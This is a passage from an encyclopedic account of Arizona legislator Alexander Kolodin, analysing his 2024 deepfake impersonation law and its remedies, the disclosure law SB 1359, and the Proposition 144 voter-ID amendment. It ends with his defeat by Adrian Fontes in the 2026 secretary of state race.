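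Intent poses a similar problem. In February 2024, Public News Service (2024) said the bill was for people who could prove an "intent to spread disinformation," which is somewhat stricter than the text. On intent, the text requires only that the maker wanted the content to pass as authentic, and a judge could infer that from a realistic video with no label. But the test concerns the maker's intent, not the publisher's. Suppose someone makes a clearly labeled deepfake as a demonstration and a rival campaign cuts off the label. The altered clip may deceive everyone who sees it, yet the campaign could argue that nobody created it to deceive. A judge might find that cutting the label created a new piece of media, but the law does not settle the point.

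The fourth requirement may give defendants their best argument. Nearly every attack ad criticizes somebody, and judges must construe the law narrowly in favor of "free and open discourse on matters of public concern." A judge could hold that a fabricated confession is a false statement of fact, not criticism. That seems the more sensible reading, since otherwise the law would fail in the cases it was written for, but Kolodin's exception is not explicit on this point.

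### Who can sue, and for what

Any Arizona citizen can sue over a digital impersonation of themselves, as can any candidate who will appear on an Arizona ballot, including candidates for president and for offices within a political party. A voter who believed an impersonation of someone else has no claim. The person depicted must sue within two years of when they learned, or should have learned, of the publication.

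The plaintiff must prove that someone published the impersonation to at least one other person without the plaintiff's consent. The plaintiff must also show either that the publisher failed to convey that the impersonation was fake or disputed, or that the fakery would not be obvious to a reasonable person. The second alternative is easy to prove, because anything that meets the third part of the definition already convinces reasonable people. A label therefore protects a publisher only if it keeps reasonable people from believing the fake.

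Websites and social networks are not liable under the law for what their users post. If the fake is part of a paid advertisement, the plaintiff can sue only whoever originated, ordered, placed or paid for it, so a television station that only airs the ad cannot be sued.

The standard of proof depends on what the plaintiff wants. According to *HB 2394*, an Arizona House of Representatives staff summary, a preponderance of the evidence means that a claim is more likely true than not, while clear and convincing evidence means that it is highly probable. Injunctive relief is a court order to do or stop doing something, such as an order to take down a video.

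| Relief | Who can obtain it | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary declaration | A candidate within 180 days of the election, or a plaintiff who meets one of four other conditions | Clear and convincing evidence |
| Permanent declaration | Any plaintiff who proves digital impersonation | Preponderance of the evidence |
| Injunctive relief and damages | Someone who is not a public figure, over a sexual or nude fake | Clear and convincing evidence |

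The four other conditions for a preliminary declaration are that the fake shows the plaintiff nude or in a sexual act, that it shows the plaintiff committing a crime, that the plaintiff can expect significant hardship or lost job opportunities without quick relief, or that the plaintiff's reputation will suffer irreparable harm.

Injunctions and damages are available only if the fake also appeals to "prurient interests" and offends local community standards, and if the publisher knew it was fake or failed to correct it within 21 days of finding out. Because candidates are public figures, they can get only a declaration under this law, even for a pornographic fake, but they can still sue on other grounds such as defamation.

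Several accounts got this wrong. KJZZ reported that candidates could get injunctive relief, although the same article correctly noted that the bill had no penalties for making a deepfake of a candidate. *Emergency Act Signed into Law To Prevent Digital Impersonation*, a bulletin from the law firm Taft, warned of "stern penalties." The bill's original short title, "candidates; digital impersonation; injunctive relief," probably added to the confusion.

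### Changes on the way to enactment

As introduced, the Arizona Legislature's *candidates; digital impersonation; injunctive relief* (2024) required only a preponderance of the evidence for a preliminary declaration. Lawmakers raised this to clear and convincing evidence and dropped a sixth ground for quick relief, "the interests of justice," which might have let a judge rule early in almost any case. They also added protections for platforms, limits on suits over paid ads, and the publisher's express right to appear and present evidence before the ruling.

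The original bill's test was whether reasonable viewers would take a clip for a true depiction and "not merely" satire or criticism. The enacted version excludes satire and criticism outright, which helps publishers when some viewers don't recognize a joke. Lawmakers widened the definition in one respect by adding still images to its list of typical media, although the original bill already referred to "a recording or image" elsewhere.

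These changes left candidates with a tougher standard for the preliminary declaration than for the permanent one. This is reasonable because a judge may have to make the preliminary ruling after two days without hearing from the other side. But the preliminary ruling is the one a candidate needs, since a permanent declaration will rarely arrive before the election.

The House elections committee approved the bill 9 to 0, and the full House passed it 55 to 0. The only recorded opposition came in the Senate elections committee, which approved it 5 to 2. The full Senate then passed it 29 to 0, and the House passed the final version 57 to 0. Hobbs signed it on May 21 (Werner, 2024, *Arizona Lawmaker Uses AI to Craft Landmark Digital Impersonation Law*). As an emergency measure, it became law immediately, but a separate clause delayed its application for fourteen days, until June 4.

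### A motion on the last Friday

Suppose that in the last week of the 2026 campaign, an anonymous account posts a realistic video of a legislative candidate admitting that she took a bribe. She sues, and the judge receives her complaint and motion on Friday, October 30. The judge has two days to rule, not counting weekends or court holidays, so the ruling is due on Tuesday, November 3, which is election day.

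The election is less than 180 days away, so she qualifies for a preliminary declaration if she can show by clear and convincing evidence that the video meets the five-part definition and that its publisher did not disclose that it was fake. She must try to notify the account's owner. If she cannot find the owner, the judge can still rule, provided she has sworn to her complaint and filed a declaration explaining why she could not serve the owner. The order must then state why the judge issued it without notice and when it expires.

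If she wins on Tuesday, she can send the declaration to reporters, but many Arizonans will already have voted by mail and the video can stay online. To be sure of a ruling by Monday, she would have needed to get her papers to the judge on Thursday. The time limit for a ruling starts when the assigned judge receives them, so a delay at the courthouse could push the ruling back another day.

No judge or jury may rely on the declaration's findings later in the case or in any other case. If she filed on October 30 and has not served the owner by January 28, 2027, 90 days later, the court must ordinarily dismiss her claim and let the declaration expire.

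### The disclosure law

Days after signing Kolodin's bill, Hobbs signed SB 1359, which instead requires a clear disclosure on deceptive AI fakes of candidates distributed within 90 days before an election. It exempts satire and parody. *Don't California My Arizona*, a commentary by Holtzman Vogel lawyers Wilson and Woynerowski, lists the fines as $10 a day for the first fifteen days and $25 a day after that. Leaving an unlabeled fake up for all 90 days would therefore cost $2,025, which a well-funded political committee could easily afford.

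SB 1359 therefore imposes the kind of penalty that Kolodin left out, though a small one. His law covers a longer period and protects people who are not candidates.

Kolodin hoped that other states would copy his approach. By June 2026, 31 states had election deepfake laws, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited in the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026). Of these, 28 required disclosures and three prohibited certain fakes even when labeled. Kolodin's law is therefore unusual, while Arizona's SB 1359 is typical.

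His approach looks safer under the First Amendment than most. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), a federal court in California struck down a ban on "materially deceptive" AI election content that let almost anyone who received the content sue for damages. It also rejected a law that made large platforms block such content, because federal law shields platforms from liability for what users post. California has appealed that second ruling. Kolodin's law avoids both problems because only the person depicted can sue and platforms are exempt.

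A federal judge in Montana, Susan Watters, ruled for a political action committee accused of breaking that state's AI election law in September 2026, Hansen reported in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*. The order stops Montana from enforcing the law against the committee and a former legislator, according to Lutey's *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (2026). Montana is not one of the three states with outright prohibitions, so the ruling is more of a warning for SB 1359 than for Kolodin's law, which doesn't require labels or punish anyone. Wilson and Woynerowski write that Arizona's framework "passes constitutional muster," but they cite no court that has ruled on it.

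### Whether a declaration is enough

In October 2025, a six-second deepfake on X showed Hobbs promising that voters would not recognize their state by the end of her next term. It drew more than 10,000 views after Republican senator Wendy Rogers reposted it. Arizona Capitol Times (2025) reported that the clip violated neither of the 2024 laws. It appeared too early for SB 1359 to apply, but Kolodin's law has no such time limit for a permanent declaration, so Hobbs could have sought one. Showing that the fake was convincing would have been harder, because the voice was not hers and people who knew her could tell.

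Kolodin told the newspaper that nobody had needed to enforce his law in 2024 and that he saw no urgent need to add to it. "We've tried the light touch, now let's see how things develop," he said. Senate Democratic leader Priya Sundareshan, whose own deepfake bill never got a hearing, doubted that the existing laws would deter anyone.

She is right about deterrence, because a publisher who loses in the ordinary case owes no fine or damages, and one who ignores the lawsuit does not even owe the plaintiff's court costs. The scarcity of deepfakes in 2024 does not show that the law worked, either. Michael Moore, the secretary of state's chief information security officer, said that there had been only a few fairly unsophisticated ones that year and that he expected more in 2026.

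Kolodin answered that "the important thing is simply that voters know the truth." A judge's finding carries more weight than a candidate's denial, especially with reporters who are unsure what to publish. But Chris McIsaac, a researcher at the R Street Institute think tank, argued that a campaign can answer a fake faster than any court can. Asking for a ruling is also risky, because if a judge turns down a candidate who cannot prove the maker's intent or the use of AI, the opponent can tell voters that a court refused to call the video fake.

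Karthik Ramakrishnan, founder of Armilla AI, suggested in 2024 that lawmakers extend existing laws instead of writing new ones. Defamation law is the obvious one to extend, but defamation suits seldom succeed in political campaigns, as YourValley's *Arizona officials combat AI election misinformation with bills, security trainings* noted. Kolodin's law at least does not require a candidate to prove that the publisher knew the content was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and the candidate can still sue for defamation.

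Kolodin was wary of other AI legislation too. In 2025 he was one of 18 House members who initially voted against HB 2678, a bill to extend the law on sexual exploitation of children to AI-generated images. Chaplik, who also voted no, later said the bill's wording had been defective. He supported the final version, which Hobbs signed.

That vote led indirectly to the first known attempt to use Kolodin's deepfake law, by its co-sponsor, Chaplik. While he was running for Congress in 2026, Conservatives for Effective Government, a Virginia-based super PAC, attacked his vote in an online ad. It also put up signs with an AI-generated picture of him in a "Worker Power" T-shirt, without disclosing that AI had made it. On July 9, twelve days before the primary, he sued for defamation and cited both 2024 deepfake laws, according to Phoenix New Times' *Joseph Chaplik sues for defamation over dark-money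 PAC's attack ads*. Neither the newspaper nor Gregg Leslie, director of Arizona State University's First Amendment Clinic, could find an earlier case that cited either law.

Chaplik asked for damages and an order to stop the ads. He can get neither under the law he had co-sponsored, because he is a public figure and the picture is not sexual, so those requests depend on his other claims. Even a declaration would be hard to win, because the picture was plainly part of a criticism of his record and the super PAC could argue that nobody would mistake it for a photograph of something he did.

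If he had asked for a preliminary declaration and the judge had received the papers on July 9, a ruling would have been due by Monday, July 13. Less than a week before the July 21 primary, the court had not held or scheduled a hearing. No ruling on his deepfake claims has become public since.

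## Second term and the race for secretary of state, 2025 to 2026

Kolodin began his second term in January 2025, when Republicans held 33 of the 60 House seats. The new speaker, Steve Montenegro, made him chair of the House Ad Hoc Committee on Election Integrity and Florida-Style Voting Systems. Kolodin also belonged to the Arizona Freedom Caucus, a group of lawmakers on the right of the Republican Party. By the end of March, he was running for secretary of state.

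### The Florida committee

The committee was temporary, like the technology panel Kolodin had chaired in his first term, but it mattered more to his party. In the Arizona House of Representatives' *House Ad Hoc Committee on Election Integrity Discusses Florida-Style Voting Reforms* (2025), he thanked Montenegro for making it "a key part of the House Majority Plan".

Kolodin liked Florida's election system mainly for the speed of its results. Under his 2024 election law, Arizona voters dropping off a mail ballot could, from 2026, show identification and have it tabulated on the spot. As chair, he drafted a bill based on Florida's system to speed up the count further. Sievers (2025) reports in *Arizona Freedom Caucus member Kolodin running for secretary of state in 2026* that both chambers passed the bill and Governor Hobbs vetoed it. A similar resolution, which would have gone to the voters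 without needing her signature, passed the House on a party-line vote.

Kolodin had supported ending no-excuse early voting and returning to neighborhood precincts of no more than 1,000 voters, which county experts called unworkable. For years, representatives of rural counties had told him and other Republicans that such changes would be difficult and costly. At the committee's hearing on January 15, he said he had come to believe them only after Justin Heap, a former Freedom Caucus member and the new Maricopa County recorder, raised the same concerns. "We've never really had somebody that we trusted on the other side," Kolodin said.

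Kolodin deserves some credit for changing his mind in public. But the counties' objections were about costs and staffing, which he could have checked even if he distrusted county officials' politics. He was also about to ask voters to make him secretary of state, a job that depends on working with all fifteen counties.

### Weapons, executions and the election calendar

Outside election law, Kolodin proposed in 2025 to repeal Arizona's ban on machine guns, silencers, sawed-off shotguns and pipe bombs. Federal law already has restrictions on many of these weapons, and he argued that the federal government should pay to enforce them. He also advanced a proposal to bring back executions by firing squad.

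In November 2025 Kolodin introduced HB 2022, which would make permanent his 2024 changes to the election calendar for meeting the federal deadline in presidential elections. The bill also states that each county party chair may name a representative, with alternates, to observe at every voting location. Kolodin described this as a clarification of existing law in the Arizona House of Representatives' *Representative Kolodin Introduces Bill to Clarify Existing Election Law* (2025).

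Kolodin blamed the calendar problem on "Congress' mistakes," although Arizona's recount law had helped cause it. His support for a permanent fix was a change of emphasis from 2024, when he had treated the fix as something to trade for signature verification rules.

### Proposition 144

Kolodin's most ambitious project of the term was an amendment to the state constitution. He introduced it on January 12, 2026, as House Concurrent Resolution 2001, and Senator Shawnna Bolick introduced a parallel version the same day, according to Ballotpedia's *Arizona Voter Identification and Citizenship Voting Requirements Amendment (2026)*. The legislature can send an amendment straight to the voters, so Hobbs could not veto it, as she did 10 of the 21 election bills that lawmakers passed that session, according to Ballotpedia's *Arizona Gov. Katie Hobbs vetoed 48% of election bills*.

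The version that the House approved on February 9, by 32 votes to 27, would have required voters to request a mail ballot and confirm their address every two years, before each general election, according to a staff summary by the Arizona House of Representatives (2026). Florida has a similar rule, under which requests for mail ballots expire after each general election. The Arizona measure would also have required voters to have given documentary proof of citizenship when they registered.

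The Senate removed those conditions. According to the Arizona House of Representatives, it also removed a promise that the state would pay for voters' identification and added a right to have a ballot tabulated at the voting location. The Senate passed its version 16 to 12, and the House gave final approval with 31 votes, the minimum needed. The measure, which Kolodin sponsored and the Senate substantially rewrote, became Proposition 144 on the ballot.

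The final version, set out in the Arizona House of Representatives' *HCR 2001*, would have applied from 2028. Some of it repeated existing law, including the rule that only citizens may vote. It also banned foreign nationals from spending money to influence an Arizona election. The main change would have required every voter to show valid government-issued proof of identity before casting a ballot, "whether voting in person or by any other method."

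Proposition 144 would have required mail voters to show government identification in addition to having their signatures verified, but it left later legislation to decide how someone voting from home would do so. This was a large gap, since more than 70 percent of Arizona voters cast their ballots by mail, according to States Newsroom.

Opponents filled in the missing details themselves. One told voters they would have to find a scanner, print a copy of their identification and file it with the government at every election. Isabel Caputi, an Arizona voter attending college in Los Angeles, asked whom she should show her identification to and wrote that the measure would permanently disenfranchise people like her. Neither outcome followed from the text, since lawmakers could have chosen a simpler method, such as having voters write an identification number on a form, but the text did not rule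 out a burdensome one.

Kolodin argued that Arizonans had watched the same election problems recur for years while trust declined. He said the amendment "puts the rules where they belong: in the Constitution," in a statement quoted in McKinnon's *This New Swing State Ballot Measure Could Change Voting in 2028* (2026). Other supporters focused on speed. One wrote in the official arguments for the measure, published as the Arizona Secretary of State's *Proposition 144*, that a long count leaves more room for doubt and that on-site tabulation would remove delays.

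That was the best argument for the measure, but the 2024 law had already given the option to people who drop off a mail ballot in person. The amendment would have protected the option from repeal and extended it to every voter. It would have sped up the count only if many people used the option, and those who mailed their ballots would have gained nothing.

In an opposing statement published by the Arizona Secretary of State, Gary Restaino, a former federal prosecutor, wrote that his office received at most one or two voter fraud referrals per election cycle, and often none. He also argued that requiring identification amounted to a poll tax, and pointed out that legislators had removed the promise of free identification at the last minute. The measure told lawmakers to fund whatever was necessary to carry it out, so they could still have paid for identification, but voters would have had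 no guarantee that they would.

The League of Women Voters of Arizona objected to a less noticed clause that allowed election laws "rationally connected to a legitimate state interest." The Arizona Senate's fact sheet listed quick results, efficiency, security and public confidence as examples of such interests. Judges uphold most laws under a test this lenient. The League warned that lawmakers could use the clause to justify future restrictions on early and mail voting. This was probably the measure's most important long-term risk for mail voters.

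Melinda Iyer and Catherine Sigmon, who run the group Civic Engagement Beyond Voting, went further, writing that Kolodin "freely admits" he designed the measure to eliminate mail voting. They did not quote him saying so, and the final version did not abolish mail voting. Still, their suspicion was understandable because Kolodin had challenged no-excuse early voting in court and supported ending it as a legislator.

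Voters rejected Proposition 144 by 53 percent to 47 percent, with 89 percent of the expected vote counted, according to Hupka (2026), in *Arizonans reject major changes to state's election procedures*. Had it passed, lawmakers would have had to settle its details before the 2028 presidential election. Democrats won control of both chambers on the same day, so Kolodin's opponents would have written the rules for mail voters.

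### The Republican primary

Kolodin announced his campaign on March 31, 2025, promising to "restore transparency to our elections once and for all" and calling Arizona's elections under Fontes a laughing stock. In his launch video, he said Gina Swoboda, then chair of the state Republican Party, had asked him to run and endorsed him. Sievers reported that Swoboda denied the endorsement within hours. She said she would support him if he won the primary but would not endorse anyone before then, and told reporters she was strongly considering running herself.

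Swoboda entered the race in February 2026. A poll that month put Kolodin at 17 percent and Swoboda at 16, with two thirds of voters undecided. By early July he led 44 percent to 20. The primary, originally set for August 4, took place on July 21. NBC News called it for Kolodin that evening (Fuhrman, 2026, *Alexander Kolodin projected as winner of the GOP primary*). He won 345,675 votes (59.8 percent) to Swoboda's 231,986 (40.2 percent). Fontes had no opponent in the Democratic primary.

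### Fontes against Kolodin

The general election was between two lawyers who had been on opposite sides of Arizona's election disputes since 2020. Fontes had defended that year's presidential election, and Kolodin had sought to overturn it (Hupka, 2026, *The midterms will decide who runs the 2028 presidential election in Arizona*).

Kolodin's distrust of election officials extended beyond the 2020 election. At a committee meeting in February 2024, he said it was "demonstrably false" that officials would never try to cheat, and that a sixth grader could see it. He cited attempts by Colorado and Maine to keep Trump off their primary ballots under the Fourteenth Amendment, which opponents had also used to challenge Kolodin's client Gosar.

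The example does not support his claim well, because a public legal dispute over who may run is very different from secretly changing the count. Colorado's Democratic secretary of state had put Trump on the ballot, and the state supreme court ruled him ineligible. Maine fits better, because its secretary of state made the decision herself, but she did so openly, under a disputed reading of the Constitution. The US Supreme Court's ruling in the Colorado case left Trump on the ballot in every state.

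The candidates argued over election security in August and debated on September 30. They differed most clearly on mail voting, as Fischer (2026) reported in *Future of mail-in voting divides rivals for AZ secretary of state*. Fontes defended the existing system and was still doing so in the last full week of October, according to Blasius (2026), in *Arizona Secretary of State Adrian Fontes makes his case*. Kolodin wanted mail voters to show identification, and his record suggested that he would have preferred far fewer people to vote by mail. The debate was also personal, according to Gerard (2026), in *Fontes and Kolodin trade insults with some policy sprinkled in*.

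Fontes also asked voters to see him as a check on the Trump administration before the 2028 presidential election (Hupka, 2026, *Democrat elected to oversee 2028 election in Arizona*). Kolodin's record on federal involvement was mixed. He complained about the deadline Congress had imposed on Arizona, but in his campaign biography he boasted of taking Fontes to court under a federal voter registration law.

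### The result

Fontes led in every published poll from August onward, though one in September put him only two points ahead. He won by more than the final polls suggested:

| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adrian Fontes (Democrat) | 1,402,340 | 54.9% |
| Alexander Kolodin (Republican) | 1,113,173 | 43.6% |
| Duwayne Collier (Green) | 38,381 | 1.5% |

The Green Party had disavowed Collier and accused him of being a Republican running to take votes from Fontes. Collier's share of the vote was far too small to affect the outcome. Kolodin carried nine of the fifteen counties, including Cochise, whose recorder he had defended over the hand count in 2022. But he lost Maricopa County, where he lives and where about 60 percent of the state's votes were cast, by 15 points. Four years earlier, Fontes had beaten Mark Finchem, a former client of Kolodin's, by less than five points statewide.

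Most Republican candidates in Arizona did about as badly as Kolodin. Andy Biggs, the candidate for governor, lost to Hobbs by 13 points and received a slightly smaller share of the vote than Kolodin. The party's candidates for Congress together won 1,116,624 votes, about 3,500 more than Kolodin. Elijah Norton, the candidate for state treasurer, lost by only about eight points, but he was running for an open seat, while Kolodin faced an incumbent. Kolodin's efforts to overturn the 2020 election may have reduced his vote, but a more conventional Republican would probably have lost too.

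Fischer and Riley reported in *Arizona GOP candidates reflect on losses* that Biggs acknowledged defeat may have been inevitable in such a year. Democrats gained ten seats in the state House, giving them a 37 to 23 majority, and won control of the state Senate. With Hobbs re-elected, they will control the governorship and both chambers for the first time since 1966. They also won the treasurer's office and raised their share of Arizona's nine congressional seats from three to five.

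Fontes certified the results on November 23. He said the absence of large protests showed that the public had rejected election conspiracy theories (Beck, 2026, *Americans done with election conspiracy theories, Secretary of State Adrian Fontes says*). He may be right, but a calm month after such lopsided results is weak evidence. The disputes of 2020 and 2022 followed much closer races, and Arizona has not had a close statewide contest for president or governor since.

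Kolodin gave up his House seat to run for secretary of state. George Khalaf, another Republican, won the seat and will succeed him in January 2027.
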